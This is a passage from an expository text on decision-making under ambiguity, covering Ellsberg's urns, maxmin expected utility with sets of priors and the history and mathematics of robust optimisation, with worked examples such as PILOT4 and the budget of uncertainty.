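Savage's theory implies that people can always find a prior by examining their own preferences. He proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected *utility* (a number measuring how good an outcome is) under a single probability distribution. His central axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, is that if two options have the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them.

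The economist Daniel Ellsberg found that many people wish to make choices that no prior can explain. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random. People first choose between bets I and II, then between III and IV. The last column gives each bet's lowest chance of winning over all possible contents of the urn.

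| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | ⅓ |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | ⅓ |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | ⅔ |

People often prefer I to II and IV to III. The first preference requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires black or yellow to be more probable than red or yellow, and hence black to be more probable than red, so no single prior satisfies both. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs of bets differ only in the payoff on yellow, which is the same for both bets within a pair.

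A second problem uses two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the known urn. Ellsberg reported that showing people a small balanced sample from the unknown urn, such as two red and two black balls, reduced their reluctance to bet on that urn but didn't remove it.

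Ellsberg's evidence was informal, mostly answers to hypothetical questions, though he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. He was more interested in people who kept their choices after he had pointed out the conflict with the axioms, as Savage did when Ellsberg last asked him. Others, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Such disagreement among experts makes it hard to dismiss the violations as careless mistakes, though it doesn't refute the axioms as advice.

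Ellsberg pointed out that the familiar worst-case rules don't explain the pattern either. If the states are the colours of the drawn ball, every bet has the same worst result, $0, and the regrets in the first pair are identical to those in the second. If the states are instead the possible contents of the urn, someone who compares bets by their lowest chance of winning will choose I over II and IV over III. The worst case is then a probability distribution, and only distributions with a one-third chance of red are allowed.

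### What a set of priors requires

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out exactly which preferences correspond to this way of choosing. In their setup, each option assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state. A mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*g* of two options gives, in every state, *f*'s lottery with probability α and *g*'s otherwise.

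Several of their axioms are standard. The chooser can rank all options consistently, small enough changes in a mixture do not reverse a strict preference, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The distinctive axioms concern mixtures:

- *Uncertainty aversion*: if *f* and *g* are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- *Certainty independence*: *f* is better than *g* exactly when α*f* + (1 − α)*h* is better than α*g* + (1 − α)*h*, for every α strictly between 0 and 1 and every option *h* that gives the same lottery in all states.

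The older theory imposes the second condition for every *h*, constant or not. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it because mixing can work as a hedge. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, and the same is true of a bet on yellow, but an even mixture of the two wins with probability ⅓ whatever the urn contains. Mixing in a constant lottery offers no such protection, so it should not reverse a preference.

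Their theorem states that the axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function *u* and a closed, convex set 𝒞 of probability distributions such that the chooser ranks options by

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal C}\;\mathbb E_P\,[u(f)].$$

If the chooser isn't indifferent between all options, 𝒞 is unique. The proof first uses preferences over constant lotteries to determine *u*, then values each remaining option at the utility of a constant lottery that the chooser finds equally good. Certainty independence means that this value scales and shifts along with the option's utilities. Uncertainty aversion means that the value of a sum of two utility profiles is at least the sum of their values. For any profile, a separating hyperplane then yields a probability distribution under which that profile's expected utility equals its value, and every other profile's expected utility is at least its own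 value. These distributions make up 𝒞.

The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if 𝒞 contains a single distribution, and depends only on the worst state if 𝒞 contains every distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that when 𝒞 is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms imply Wald's original criterion rather than the version based on regret. The theorem therefore gives worst-case choice a foundation in preferences, without treating Nature as an opponent. But it derives 𝒞 from a person's choices, and a very cautious person may have the same 𝒞 as a very ignorant one, so the theorem can't establish which set the evidence supports.

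A later defence of the worst-case rule, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, uses one set of priors to define two rankings. Choosing *f* over *g* is "objectively rational" if *f* has at least as high an expected utility as *g* under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if *f*'s lowest expected utility is at least as high as *g*'s. In Ellsberg's urn, red is likelier than black under some priors and less likely under others, so the first standard doesn't rank bets I and II. Someone who has to choose between them can still use the second standard and compare their lowest expected utilities.

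### Improbable disasters

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin in 1975, in response to the philosopher John Rawls, who had adopted the rule. Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin recommends the bad job because the plane could crash, however unlikely that is.

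Sniedovich stresses in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that Wald's rule is for cases without known probabilities, so it does not apply to flying, where airlines have accident records. But this limits the rule to very few decisions, and Savage's bet on car engines shows that people often have reasonable opinions about probabilities even without records.

Harsanyi's objection defeats maximin over outcomes, but maximin over a set of priors avoids it if the set excludes exaggerated probabilities. Suppose that taking the bad job loses 1 unit and a crash loses 10,000. If the highest crash probability in the set is one in 100,000, flying has a worst-case expected loss of 0.1, so the traveller takes the better job. The decision changes only if the set includes probabilities above one in 10,000.

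One may still doubt that a sharp boundary makes sense, with some distributions taken fully seriously and others ignored. The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced it with a penalty. They start from a reference distribution *Q* and let an imagined opponent choose any *P*, at a cost that grows with its distance from *Q*. In terms of losses, the value of an action is

$$\max_P\;\{\mathbb E_P[L]-\theta\,D(P\,\|\,Q)\}\;=\;\theta\ln\mathbb E_Q\!\left[e^{L/\theta}\right],$$

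where *D* is relative entropy, the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) under *P*. A large θ makes departures from *Q* expensive and brings the value close to the ordinary expected loss.

The penalty gives less weight to unlikely distributions, but an improbable disaster can still decide the choice. If *Q* gives a crash a probability of one in a million and θ = 2,000, flying has a penalised worst-case loss of about 0.29, which is less than the bad job's loss of 1. With θ = 1,000, the figure for flying rises to about 22, because the opponent now raises the crash probability to around 2 per cent. The bad job is then the better choice. The decision therefore depends on θ, which the decision-maker has to choose, just as they would have to choose the set of distributions.

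Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave these preferences a common foundation in 2006 by allowing any suitable penalty function *c*(*P*) in place of θ*D*. A penalty of zero inside 𝒞 and infinity outside it gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The wider class requires only a weaker form of certainty independence, under which the size of the stakes may affect how cautious someone is. In the example with θ = 2,000, doubling every loss makes the traveller refuse to fly, whereas a fixed set of priors would leave the choice unchanged.

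### When new evidence arrives

Sets of priors create a further difficulty when new information arrives. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, bet III wins on red or yellow, and bet IV wins on black or yellow. Suppose someone holds bet IV and will learn whether the ball is yellow before they may switch to bet III. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, updating every prior by Bayes' rule gives red a probability between ⅓ and 1, and black a probability between 0 and ⅔. The lowest chance of winning is now ⅓ for bet III and 0 for bet IV, so a person choosing by the worst case switches.

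They are then certain to get the result of bet III, which they originally thought worse. A person who foresees this would prefer not to hear the news, since it lowers their guaranteed chance of winning from ⅔ to ⅓. Free information was useless to the owner of the ladder, and here it is harmful.

One remedy is to commit to the original plan. Another, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described in 2003, is to require the set to contain every combination of its probabilities for the news and its updated probabilities after the news. This makes choices consistent over time, but in Ellsberg's urn the set then includes distributions that give red any probability from 1/9 to 1, even though the person knows that a third of the balls are red. The person therefore prefers bet III from the start, and Ellsberg's pattern disappears.

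Ellsberg's urn is the clearest case for using a set of priors, because the known share of red balls limits the set, no evidence favours one mixture of black and yellow over another, and the chooser bets only once. But a set is harder to justify when its limits are guesses, or when the chooser will keep learning and revising. Optimisation researchers often specify such sets in advance as computational tools, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms provide no evidence for those limits.

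## How did worst-case optimisation become computable?

A linear program minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints, such as the amount of material a factory has. Planners rarely know all the coefficients exactly. If they want a plan that works for every value in some range, each constraint becomes infinitely many, one for each possible value of its coefficients, and a computer can't check them one by one. In the 1990s, optimisation researchers showed that a few ordinary constraints can often replace this infinite set. This made worst-case planning practical for large linear problems, although it remains hard for some other kinds of constraint and for decisions that can wait until more is known.

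### The robust counterpart

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, start from three assumptions:

- The decision-maker fixes every decision before learning the true data.
- The decision-maker is fully responsible for the consequences if the data lie in a declared uncertainty set 𝒰, and not responsible if they lie outside it.
- The constraints are hard, so no violation is tolerable, however small, while the data are in 𝒰.

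An acceptable plan is then a fixed list of numbers *x* that satisfies the constraints for all data in 𝒰. Among these plans, the natural choice is the one whose largest possible cost is smallest. For a linear program with cost *c*ᵀ*x* and constraints *Ax* ≤ *b*, this gives the *robust counterpart*:

$$\min_x\Big\{\max_{(c,A,b)\in\mathcal U} c^{\top}x \;:\; Ax\le b\ \text{ for all } (c,A,b)\in\mathcal U\Big\}.$$

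If only the cost is uncertain, the problem is a minimax choice among fixed plans, with the data as the unknown state. Uncertain constraints fit the same scheme if any violation counts as an infinite loss.

The book's introductory example is a company that makes drugs from two raw materials. The first contains 0.01 grams of the active agent per kilogram, give or take 0.5 per cent, and the second contains 0.02 grams, give or take 2 per cent. At the nominal values the second is very slightly cheaper per gram of agent, so under the ordinary optimal plan the company buys only the second and expects a profit of $8,820. If the second material's content turns out to be 2 per cent low and the company cuts production to match, the profit falls by 21 per cent, to $6,929. Low content is always worse for the company, so the robust counterpart is the same linear program with both contents at their lowest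 values. Under its solution, the company buys only the first material and has a guaranteed profit of $8,295.

A common alternative to worst-case optimisation is to treat the data as random and require each constraint to hold with high probability. Ben-Tal and colleagues object that the data in a particular planning problem are often fixed numbers that nobody has measured exactly, with no meaningful distribution. The probabilistic approach can also be harder to compute. Even if the uncertain coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed over known intervals, calculating the probability that a linear constraint fails is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding the worst case over the same intervals takes a single sum.

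### One linear constraint

The task reduces to handling one constraint at a time. If the cost is uncertain, we can move it into the constraints by minimising a new variable *t* subject to *c*ᵀ*x* ≤ *t*. Each constraint must hold for all the data in the set, so we can treat the constraints separately.

Take a constraint *a*ᵀ*x* ≤ *b* in which *b* is known and *a* may be anywhere in a set 𝒰. It holds for every *a* in the set exactly when

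$$\max_{a\in\mathcal U}\,a^{\top}x\;\le\; b.$$

For a given plan *x*, the left side is a single number. The remaining work is to find a usable expression for it.

**Box.** Suppose each coefficient *a*ⱼ lies within δⱼ of a nominal value *ā*ⱼ. The worst value is *ā*ⱼ + δⱼ if *x*ⱼ is positive and *ā*ⱼ − δⱼ if *x*ⱼ is negative. Either way the uncertainty adds δⱼ|*x*ⱼ|, and the constraint becomes

$$\bar a^{\top}x+\sum_j\delta_j|x_j|\;\le\; b.$$

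Absolute values are not linear, but replacing each |*x*ⱼ| with a new variable *u*ⱼ and requiring −*u*ⱼ ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ gives a linear program again. A constraint with 50 uncertain coefficients then becomes 101 inequalities, whereas writing it out at every corner of the box would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

**Ellipsoid.** In an ellipsoid the coefficients cannot all reach their extremes at once. Write *a* = *ā* + *P*ζ, where the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's size and shape and ζ is any vector of length at most 1. Then *a*ᵀ*x* = *ā*ᵀ*x* + ζᵀ(*P*ᵀ*x*). The second term is largest when ζ has length 1 and points in the same direction as *P*ᵀ*x*, and it then equals the length of *P*ᵀ*x*. The constraint becomes

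$$\bar a^{\top}x+\|P^{\top}x\|_2\;\le\; b.$$

This is a *second-order cone constraint*, one that limits the length of a vector by a linear expression.

**Polyhedron.** Suppose the set consists of all *a* that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, *Da* ≤ *d*. Finding the worst *a* is then a linear program in its own right. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, replace it with its dual. By linear programming duality, a close relative of von Neumann's minimax theorem,

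$$\max_a\{a^{\top}x: Da\le d\}\;=\;\min_p\{d^{\top}p: D^{\top}p=x,\ p\ge 0\}.$$

So the constraint holds for every *a* in the polyhedron exactly when some *p* ≥ 0 satisfies *D*ᵀ*p* = *x* and *d*ᵀ*p* ≤ *b*. If such a *p* exists, the constraint holds because *a*ᵀ*x* = *p*ᵀ*Da* ≤ *p*ᵀ*d* ≤ *b*. Conversely, if the constraint holds, such a *p* exists by duality. A solver can search for *p* and *x* together, so the robust problem is an ordinary linear program with some extra variables.

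In a two-variable example, a workshop has 1,100 kg of material and makes two products that earn the same profit per unit. Product 1 needs 8.8 kg per unit, give or take 2 kg, and product 2 needs 9.2 kg, give or take 1 kg. The workshop wants to make as many units as possible. In the table, the ellipse has the same centre as the box and touches its sides. The polyhedron is the box with the added condition that the two requirements total at most 20 kg.

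| Uncertainty set | Constraint | Best *x*₁, *x*₂ | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8*x*₁ + 9.2*x*₂ ≤ 1,100 | 125, 0 | 125 |
| Box | 10.8*x*₁ + 10.2*x*₂ ≤ 1,100 | 0, 107.8 | 107.8 |
| Ellipse | 8.8*x*₁ + 9.2*x*₂ + √(4*x*₁² + *x*₂²) ≤ 1,100 | 30, 80 | 110 |
| Polyhedron | 10.8*p*₁ + 10.2*p*₂ + 20*p*₃ ≤ 1,100, with *x*₁ = *p*₁ + *p*₃ and *x*₂ = *p*₂ + *p*₃ | 55, 55 | 110 |

The plan that ignores uncertainty could need as much as 1,350 kg. With the box, the workshop makes only product 2, whose highest requirement is lower. With the ellipse, it makes both products, because they can't both need their maximum at once. That plan uses 264 + 736 = 1,000 kg at the nominal values, and the uncertainty can add up to √(60² + 80²) = 100 kg. For the polyhedron, the solver finds *p* = (0, 0, 55), which proves that the plan is safe. Making 55 units of each product takes 55(*a*₁ + *a*₂) kg, which is at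 most 55 × 20 = 1,100 kg.

Under a mild technical condition, the duality argument extends to any convex set defined by linear, second-order cone or *semidefinite* constraints. (A semidefinite constraint requires that a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on the variables has no negative eigenvalues.) Requiring the set to be convex does not limit the method here, because a plan that satisfies a linear constraint for two values of the data also satisfies it for any weighted average of them. The next section discusses how large to make the set.

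### Two quiet decades and a revival

The box case is the oldest. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, considered activities that each use a bundle of resources, where the planner knows only that activity *j*'s bundle lies in a convex set *K*ⱼ. Running the activities at levels *x*ⱼ ≥ 0 is feasible if every possible total fits within the resource set *K*:

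$$x_1K_1+x_2K_2+\dots+x_nK_n\subseteq K.$$

If *K* only sets an upper limit on each resource, the bundles vary independently and every coefficient takes its largest value, as in the box row of the table. An auxiliary linear program then solves the problem. In *Exact Solutions of Inexact Linear Programs*, Falk (1976) treated uncertainty in the objective and gave computer-implementable conditions for recognising the maximin solution.

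Little work followed for twenty years. Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject from that period, a slight undercount. *A Duality Theory for Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints* (Soyster, 1974) extended Soyster's earlier work to uncertain objectives, and *Constraint Qualifications for Inexact Linear Programs* (1979) gave two examples in which his duality results fail without further assumptions.

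Two groups then took up the subject independently. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, at the Technion in Haifa, wrote a report on uncertain linear programs in 1995. In Paris, Laurent El Ghaoui and Lebret studied least-squares problems with uncertain data, and worked with Oustry on uncertain semidefinite programs. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) say they learned of the Paris papers while writing their own. By 2000, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski had collaborated on a handbook chapter, *Robustness*.

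Control engineers had been thinking about worst cases for much longer. In the early 1930s Bode and others studied the stability margin of feedback amplifiers, which is the feedback gain needed to make the system unstable. An unstable system can be so dangerous that engineers want to exclude bad parameter values even if they are improbable. In the late 1980s control engineers criticised the prevailing design methods, which relied on stochastic optimisation, because they guaranteed no such margin. The robust control methods that followed led to difficult optimisation problems, which researchers approximated with semidefinite programs. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that their definition of a feasible plan is the same as the one in robust control.

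The revival also depended on better algorithms. Interior-point methods solve a convex program by moving through the inside of the feasible region, and they handle linear, second-order cone and semidefinite constraints in polynomial time. In 1994, Nesterov and Nemirovski published a book on these methods, and El Ghaoui and three co-authors published one on semidefinite constraints in control. So when an ellipsoidal uncertainty set turned a linear program into a second-order cone program, the founders could already solve it at a realistic size. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski made computational tractability an explicit requirement, in addition to requiring that the constraints hold for all data in the set.

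One of their examples is a cantilever arm made of thin bars. Its compliance is the energy it stores under a load, and a stiffer arm has lower compliance. The arm that is best for the intended load has a compliance of 1, but a different force only a tenth as large raises its compliance to more than 3,000. The robust design allows for an ellipsoid of loads that contains the intended load and all such small ones. Its compliance is 1.0024 under the intended load and 1.003 in the worst case under the small ones.

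Wald seems to have had little direct influence on robust optimisation. *Robust Convex Optimization* cites books on robust control, semidefinite constraints and interior-point methods but nothing by Wald, and it mentions statistics and decision theory only as fields with a large literature on uncertain objectives. The optimisers were mainly concerned with constraints, whose violation can make a structure collapse, and they seem to have reached the worst-case rule through engineering.

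### Where the computation gets hard

The derivations for one constraint all rely on *a*ᵀ*x* being linear in the uncertain data, because maximising a linear function over a convex set is usually easy. Other constraints are convex but not linear in the data. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and there is no general shortcut for finding which one. Ben-Tal and colleagues give an example that contains no decision at all. For a known positive semidefinite matrix *B*, one has to check whether

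$$\sum_i|(B\zeta)_i|\le 1\quad\text{for every }\zeta\text{ with entries between }-1\text{ and }1.$$

This amounts to maximising ζᵀ*B*ζ over the box, which is NP-hard even if an error of just under 4 per cent is acceptable.

The table shows what kind of problem the robust counterpart is for different constraints, using results from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and from the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues. "NP-hard" refers to the general case, and some special cases are easier.

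| Constraints of the ordinary problem | Data in an ellipsoid | Data in a polyhedron |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Second-order cone program | Linear program |
| Convex quadratic | Semidefinite program | NP-hard |
| Second-order cone | Semidefinite program, with minor restrictions | NP-hard |
| Semidefinite | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A short list of scenarios is easy to handle, since one can repeat each constraint for every scenario. But a box has too many corners for this to help in large problems.

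For the NP-hard cases, researchers use *safe approximations*, which are tractable sets of constraints whose solutions all satisfy the robust counterpart, though they may exclude some robust solutions. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, approximated the robust counterpart with a single semidefinite program when the data lie in a box or an intersection of ellipsoids. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2004), in *On Approximate Robust Counterparts of Uncertain Semidefinite and Conic Quadratic Programs*, found safe approximations for certain NP-hard constraints and proved them tight up to a constant factor. A solution that fails such an approximation may still be robust, but it would stop being robust if the uncertainty set grew by that factor.

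Integer variables create a separate difficulty, because mixed-integer linear programs are typically intractable even when the data are certain. With a polyhedral uncertainty set, the robust counterpart of such a program is another mixed-integer linear program.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The three assumptions are often too strict. If some violation is tolerable, one can require a constraint to hold for all data in the uncertainty set and limit its violation outside the set to a fixed multiple of the data's distance from the set. In *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe this variant and a more ambitious one for decisions that can be delayed.

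Suppose two shops can each demand up to 100 units, but their total demand never exceeds 100. A supplier who must deliver before seeing the demands has to send 100 units to each shop. The limit on total demand doesn't help, because each shop's constraint has to hold in that shop's own worst case. If the supplier can wait until the demands are known, the most it ever has to send falls from 200 units to 100.

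The *adjustable robust counterpart* replaces each decision that can wait with the best function of the data known by then. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe it as usually "severely computationally intractable", since it is generally unclear how a computer could store an arbitrary function of many variables. They know of only two general classes of linear problem where it is tractable. In one, each constraint has its own separate data, and waiting brings no benefit. In the other, the uncertainty set is given by a list of scenarios. Linearity alone is not enough, because the NP-hard check in the last section can be written as a linear problem with variables *y*ᵢ that may depend on ζ and must satisfy −*y*ᵢ ≤ (*B*ζ)ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ and ∑*y*ᵢ ≤ 1.

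Their practical remedy is to allow only *affine* rules, in which a decision is a constant plus a weighted sum of the observed data. The solver then chooses a finite number of constants and weights. If the coefficients of the adjustable decisions are certain, the constraints remain linear in the data and the earlier derivations apply. In the shop example, "deliver exactly what the shop demands" is an affine rule, so the restriction does not worsen the solution. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also report that affine rules can make inventory plans much less conservative.

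But sometimes affine rules don't help at all. Suppose each shop may have a shortage or a surplus, and needs enough van capacity to move that many units in or out. The sizes of the two imbalances never add up to more than 100 units, so a supplier who can adjust freely needs a total capacity of 100, and one who can't needs 200. An affine rule has to give the first shop a capacity of at least 100 both when it is 100 units short and when it has 100 too many. It must therefore give that shop at least 100 at the midpoint, where neither shop has an imbalance. The same is true of the second shop, so the rule needs a total capacity of at least 200 at the midpoint, which is no better than not adjusting.

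Auxiliary variables can accidentally cause a similar problem. With known prices, "spending is at most the budget" is equivalent to "spending plus the amount left over equals the budget". If prices are uncertain and the model fixes the leftover amount in advance, the equation generally can't hold at every price, even for a plan that never exceeds the budget. Modellers can avoid this by keeping the inequality.

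### Robust Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is a model of repeated decisions. At each step the process is in some state *s*, the decision-maker takes an action *a* at a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), and the next state *s*′ follows with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. If these probabilities are known, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Ben-Tal and colleagues devote a chapter to the robust version. Let Nature choose the probabilities *p* from a set 𝒫(*s*, *a*), and write *V*ₜ(*s*) for the lowest worst-case expected cost from step *t* onwards. The recursion is

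$$V_t(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

The inner maximisation is linear in *p*, so it is the same kind of problem as finding the worst coefficients of a linear constraint.

However, the recursion gives the true worst case only if Nature's choices are independent across states, so that bad probabilities in one state don't rule out bad probabilities in another. Suppose a ferry makes an outbound and a return trip in a steady wind. The wind delays the outbound trip with probability *p* and the return trip with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and each delay costs 10. The expected cost of the round trip is 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10, whatever *p* is. The recursion takes the worst case for each trip separately, so it uses a delay probability of 0.8 for both and gives 16. A traveller relying on it would therefore choose a train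 that costs 12, although the ferry's expected cost is only 10.

This independence condition closely resembles the one Epstein and Schneider imposed on sets of priors, and it has the same drawback. Enlarging the set to meet the condition adds combinations that the modeller knows are impossible. The recursion still gives a valid guarantee, because it can only overstate the worst-case cost.

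## How large should the uncertainty set be, and what does it cost?

A larger uncertainty set gives a stronger guarantee but leaves fewer acceptable plans, so the best remaining plan is often worse. The loss varies greatly between problems. Across 90 standard linear programs, protecting against small errors worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent, while in one antenna design the robust optimum was several times worse than the ordinary one. Probability can help in choosing the size, because many independent errors rarely all do harm at once.

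### Ninety test problems

NETLIB is a public library of linear programs, mostly from real applications, that researchers use to test solvers. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examines how small errors in the coefficients would affect the optimal solutions to 90 of these problems.

The library does not record which coefficients are uncertain, so they had to be identified by a rule, which Ben-Tal and colleagues describe in a 2002 survey. The rule treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equation or could be written as a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and as uncertain otherwise. A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem, whereas one like −8.598819 is probably a measurement or a forecast.

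Random errors of 0.01 per cent made the ordinary optimal plan violate some constraint by more than 50 per cent of its right-hand side in 13 of the 90 problems. In six of those the violation exceeded 100 per cent, and in a problem called PILOT4 it reached 210,000 per cent. Yet robust plans that allowed for errors ten times as large, 0.1 per cent, worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent in every problem. Allowing for errors of 1 per cent worsened it by up to 10 per cent in some problems.

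### Why PILOT4 failed and why the repair was cheap

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal and colleagues print one of these constraints, number 372, in full. At the optimal plan, only eight of its terms are non-zero. One is a variable with a coefficient of exactly 1, and the other seven have uncertain coefficients and count against it. With the numbers filled in, the constraint reads

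$$104{,}958.3-104{,}934.9\;\ge\;23.4.$$

The plan meets the requirement of 23.4 exactly, but only as the small difference between two large numbers. If all seven uncertain coefficients are 0.1 per cent too low in the data, the number being subtracted rises by 104.9, and the plan falls short by about 450 per cent of the requirement. Even when the errors were independent and random, at up to 0.1 per cent each, the plan violated the constraint in half of 1,000 trials, and by more than 150 per cent of the requirement in 18 per cent of them.

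A failure rate of one half is normal for a constraint that the plan meets exactly, since symmetric errors are as likely to violate the constraint as to leave slack. Linear programs tend to produce such constraints because a solver usually returns a corner of the feasible region, where several constraints hold with equality. Constraint 372 is unusual in the size of its violation.

The repair worsens the objective only slightly because a shortfall of 105 is large compared with 23.4 but tiny compared with 104,958. Raising the one variable whose coefficient is known exactly by 0.1 per cent would restore this constraint. The other 409 constraints might have made that change harder to accommodate, but the robust plan's small loss in the objective implies that they left enough room. In general, adding a small margin to a constraint worsens the objective by roughly the margin multiplied by the constraint's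 *shadow price*, which is how much the objective worsens per unit of tightening. The percentage violations in the study measure something else, so they are a poor guide to this loss.

For plans that only use up resources, the profit lost to robustness has a simple upper limit. Suppose all quantities are non-negative and each coefficient may be up to a fraction ε higher than its nominal value. Dividing the whole plan by 1 + ε makes it safe, and profit falls by less than a fraction ε. This argument fails when large terms of opposite sign nearly cancel.

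An antenna example from the 2002 survey shows how badly a design can perform when such cancellation is lost. The antenna has 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each one. The response should be nearly uniform in a narrow band of directions and as small as possible in most others. In the ordinary optimal design, the largest unwanted response is 0.018. With random errors of 0.1 per cent in the amplification, it was between 97 and 536 in 100 trials, so the design must rely on enormous signals cancelling out. A robust design based on a box has an unwanted response of 0.110, and one based on an ellipsoid has 0.065.

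Robustness here makes the unwanted response about six times, or nearly four times, as large as at the ordinary optimum. This comparison overstates what the designer gives up, because no antenna with errors of this size would achieve the optimum's 0.018.

### Swapping certainty for a smaller margin

The ellipsoid does better than the box in the antenna problem because it excludes cases where every error is as bad as possible. Suppose a constraint has 100 uncertain coefficients, each multiplied by a variable equal to 1. The errors ζ₁, …, ζ₁₀₀ are independent, symmetric around zero and at most one unit in size, and the plan needs a margin that covers their sum. A box allows every error to equal 1, so the margin must be 100. With an ellipsoid of radius Ω, which is a ball in this case, the margin is Ω times the length of the vector of variables *x*, or 10Ω, which is 30 when Ω = 3.

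The smaller margin no longer guarantees that the constraint holds, but one can bound the probability of failure. For any plan *x*, margin *t* and positive number λ,

$$P\Big(\sum_j\zeta_jx_j>t\Big)\;\le\;e^{-\lambda t}\prod_j\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda x_j\zeta_j}\big]\;\le\;e^{-\lambda t+\lambda^2\|x\|_2^2/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because exp(λ(∑ζⱼ*x*ⱼ − *t*)) is at least 1 whenever the constraint fails, and its expected value splits into a product when the errors are independent. For the second, E[exp(*s*ζ)] is largest when ζ is always +1 or −1. It then equals (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2, which is at most exp(*s*²/2). Setting *t* = Ω‖*x*‖₂ and choosing the best λ, which is Ω/‖*x*‖₂, gives

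$$P\Big(\sum_j\zeta_jx_j>\Omega\|x\|_2\Big)\;\le\;e^{-\Omega^2/2}.$$

For Ω = 3 the bound is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1 per cent. Accepting this chance of failure reduces the margin by 70 per cent. The bound holds for every distribution that meets the conditions, so it is usually pessimistic. If each error is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true probability of failure is about 0.1 per cent.

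In the coin example, the list of 100 errors, each +1 or −1, is never inside the ball, because its length is always 10 and the ball's radius is 3. The constraint depends only on the sum of the errors, so the ball has to be large enough only in that one direction. A ball that contained every possible list of errors would need a radius of 10, and the margin would be 100 again. Choosing a set by how likely it is to contain the true data can therefore lead to a larger margin than necessary.

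The saving grows with the number of coefficients, because the box's margin increases in proportion to that number and the ellipsoid's only in proportion to its square root. Adding constraints increases the margin little. The chance that at least one of 410 constraints fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, and a radius of about 4.6 keeps that sum below 1 per cent. In the example, the margin would rise from 30 to 46.

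An ellipsoid does not reduce the required margin if only a few errors matter. With fewer than nine equal errors, an ellipsoid of radius 3 requires a larger margin than the box. It also does so for constraint 372 in PILOT4, where one term accounts for half the uncertain total: at the 0.1 per cent level, the box requires a margin of 105 and the ellipsoid 182. Cases like this may help explain why the two kinds of set gave similar results in the NETLIB study. Using the intersection of the two sets avoids the larger margin.

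The calculation also depends heavily on independence. If one badly calibrated instrument causes all 100 errors, they rise and fall together, and their sum could be +100 half the time, far above a margin of 30. A planner who knows the covariance matrix can instead require a margin of Ω standard deviations of the total error. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that for normally distributed errors, Ω = 5.24 gives a violation probability of about one in a million. They recommend this approach only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare.

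### A budget of errors

An ellipsoid turns a linear constraint into a second-order cone constraint, which is inconvenient when some variables must be whole numbers. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, found a way to keep the problem linear. They let the planner set a *budget of uncertainty* Γ, the number of coefficients in a constraint that may take their worst values at once. Let *w*ⱼ = δⱼ|*x*ⱼ| be the most harm that an error in coefficient *j* can do. The constraint becomes

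$$\bar a^{\top}x+\big(\text{sum of the }\Gamma\text{ largest }w_j\big)\;\le\;b.$$

Setting Γ = 0 ignores uncertainty, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's box. If Γ isn't a whole number, one more coefficient may vary over part of its range.

The solver doesn't know in advance which *w*ⱼ will be largest, and there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to pick 30 coefficients out of 100. Linear programming duality avoids listing them, because

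$$\text{sum of the }\Gamma\text{ largest }w_j\;=\;\min_{q,r\ge0}\Big\{\Gamma q+\sum_j r_j:\;q+r_j\ge w_j\text{ for all }j\Big\}.$$

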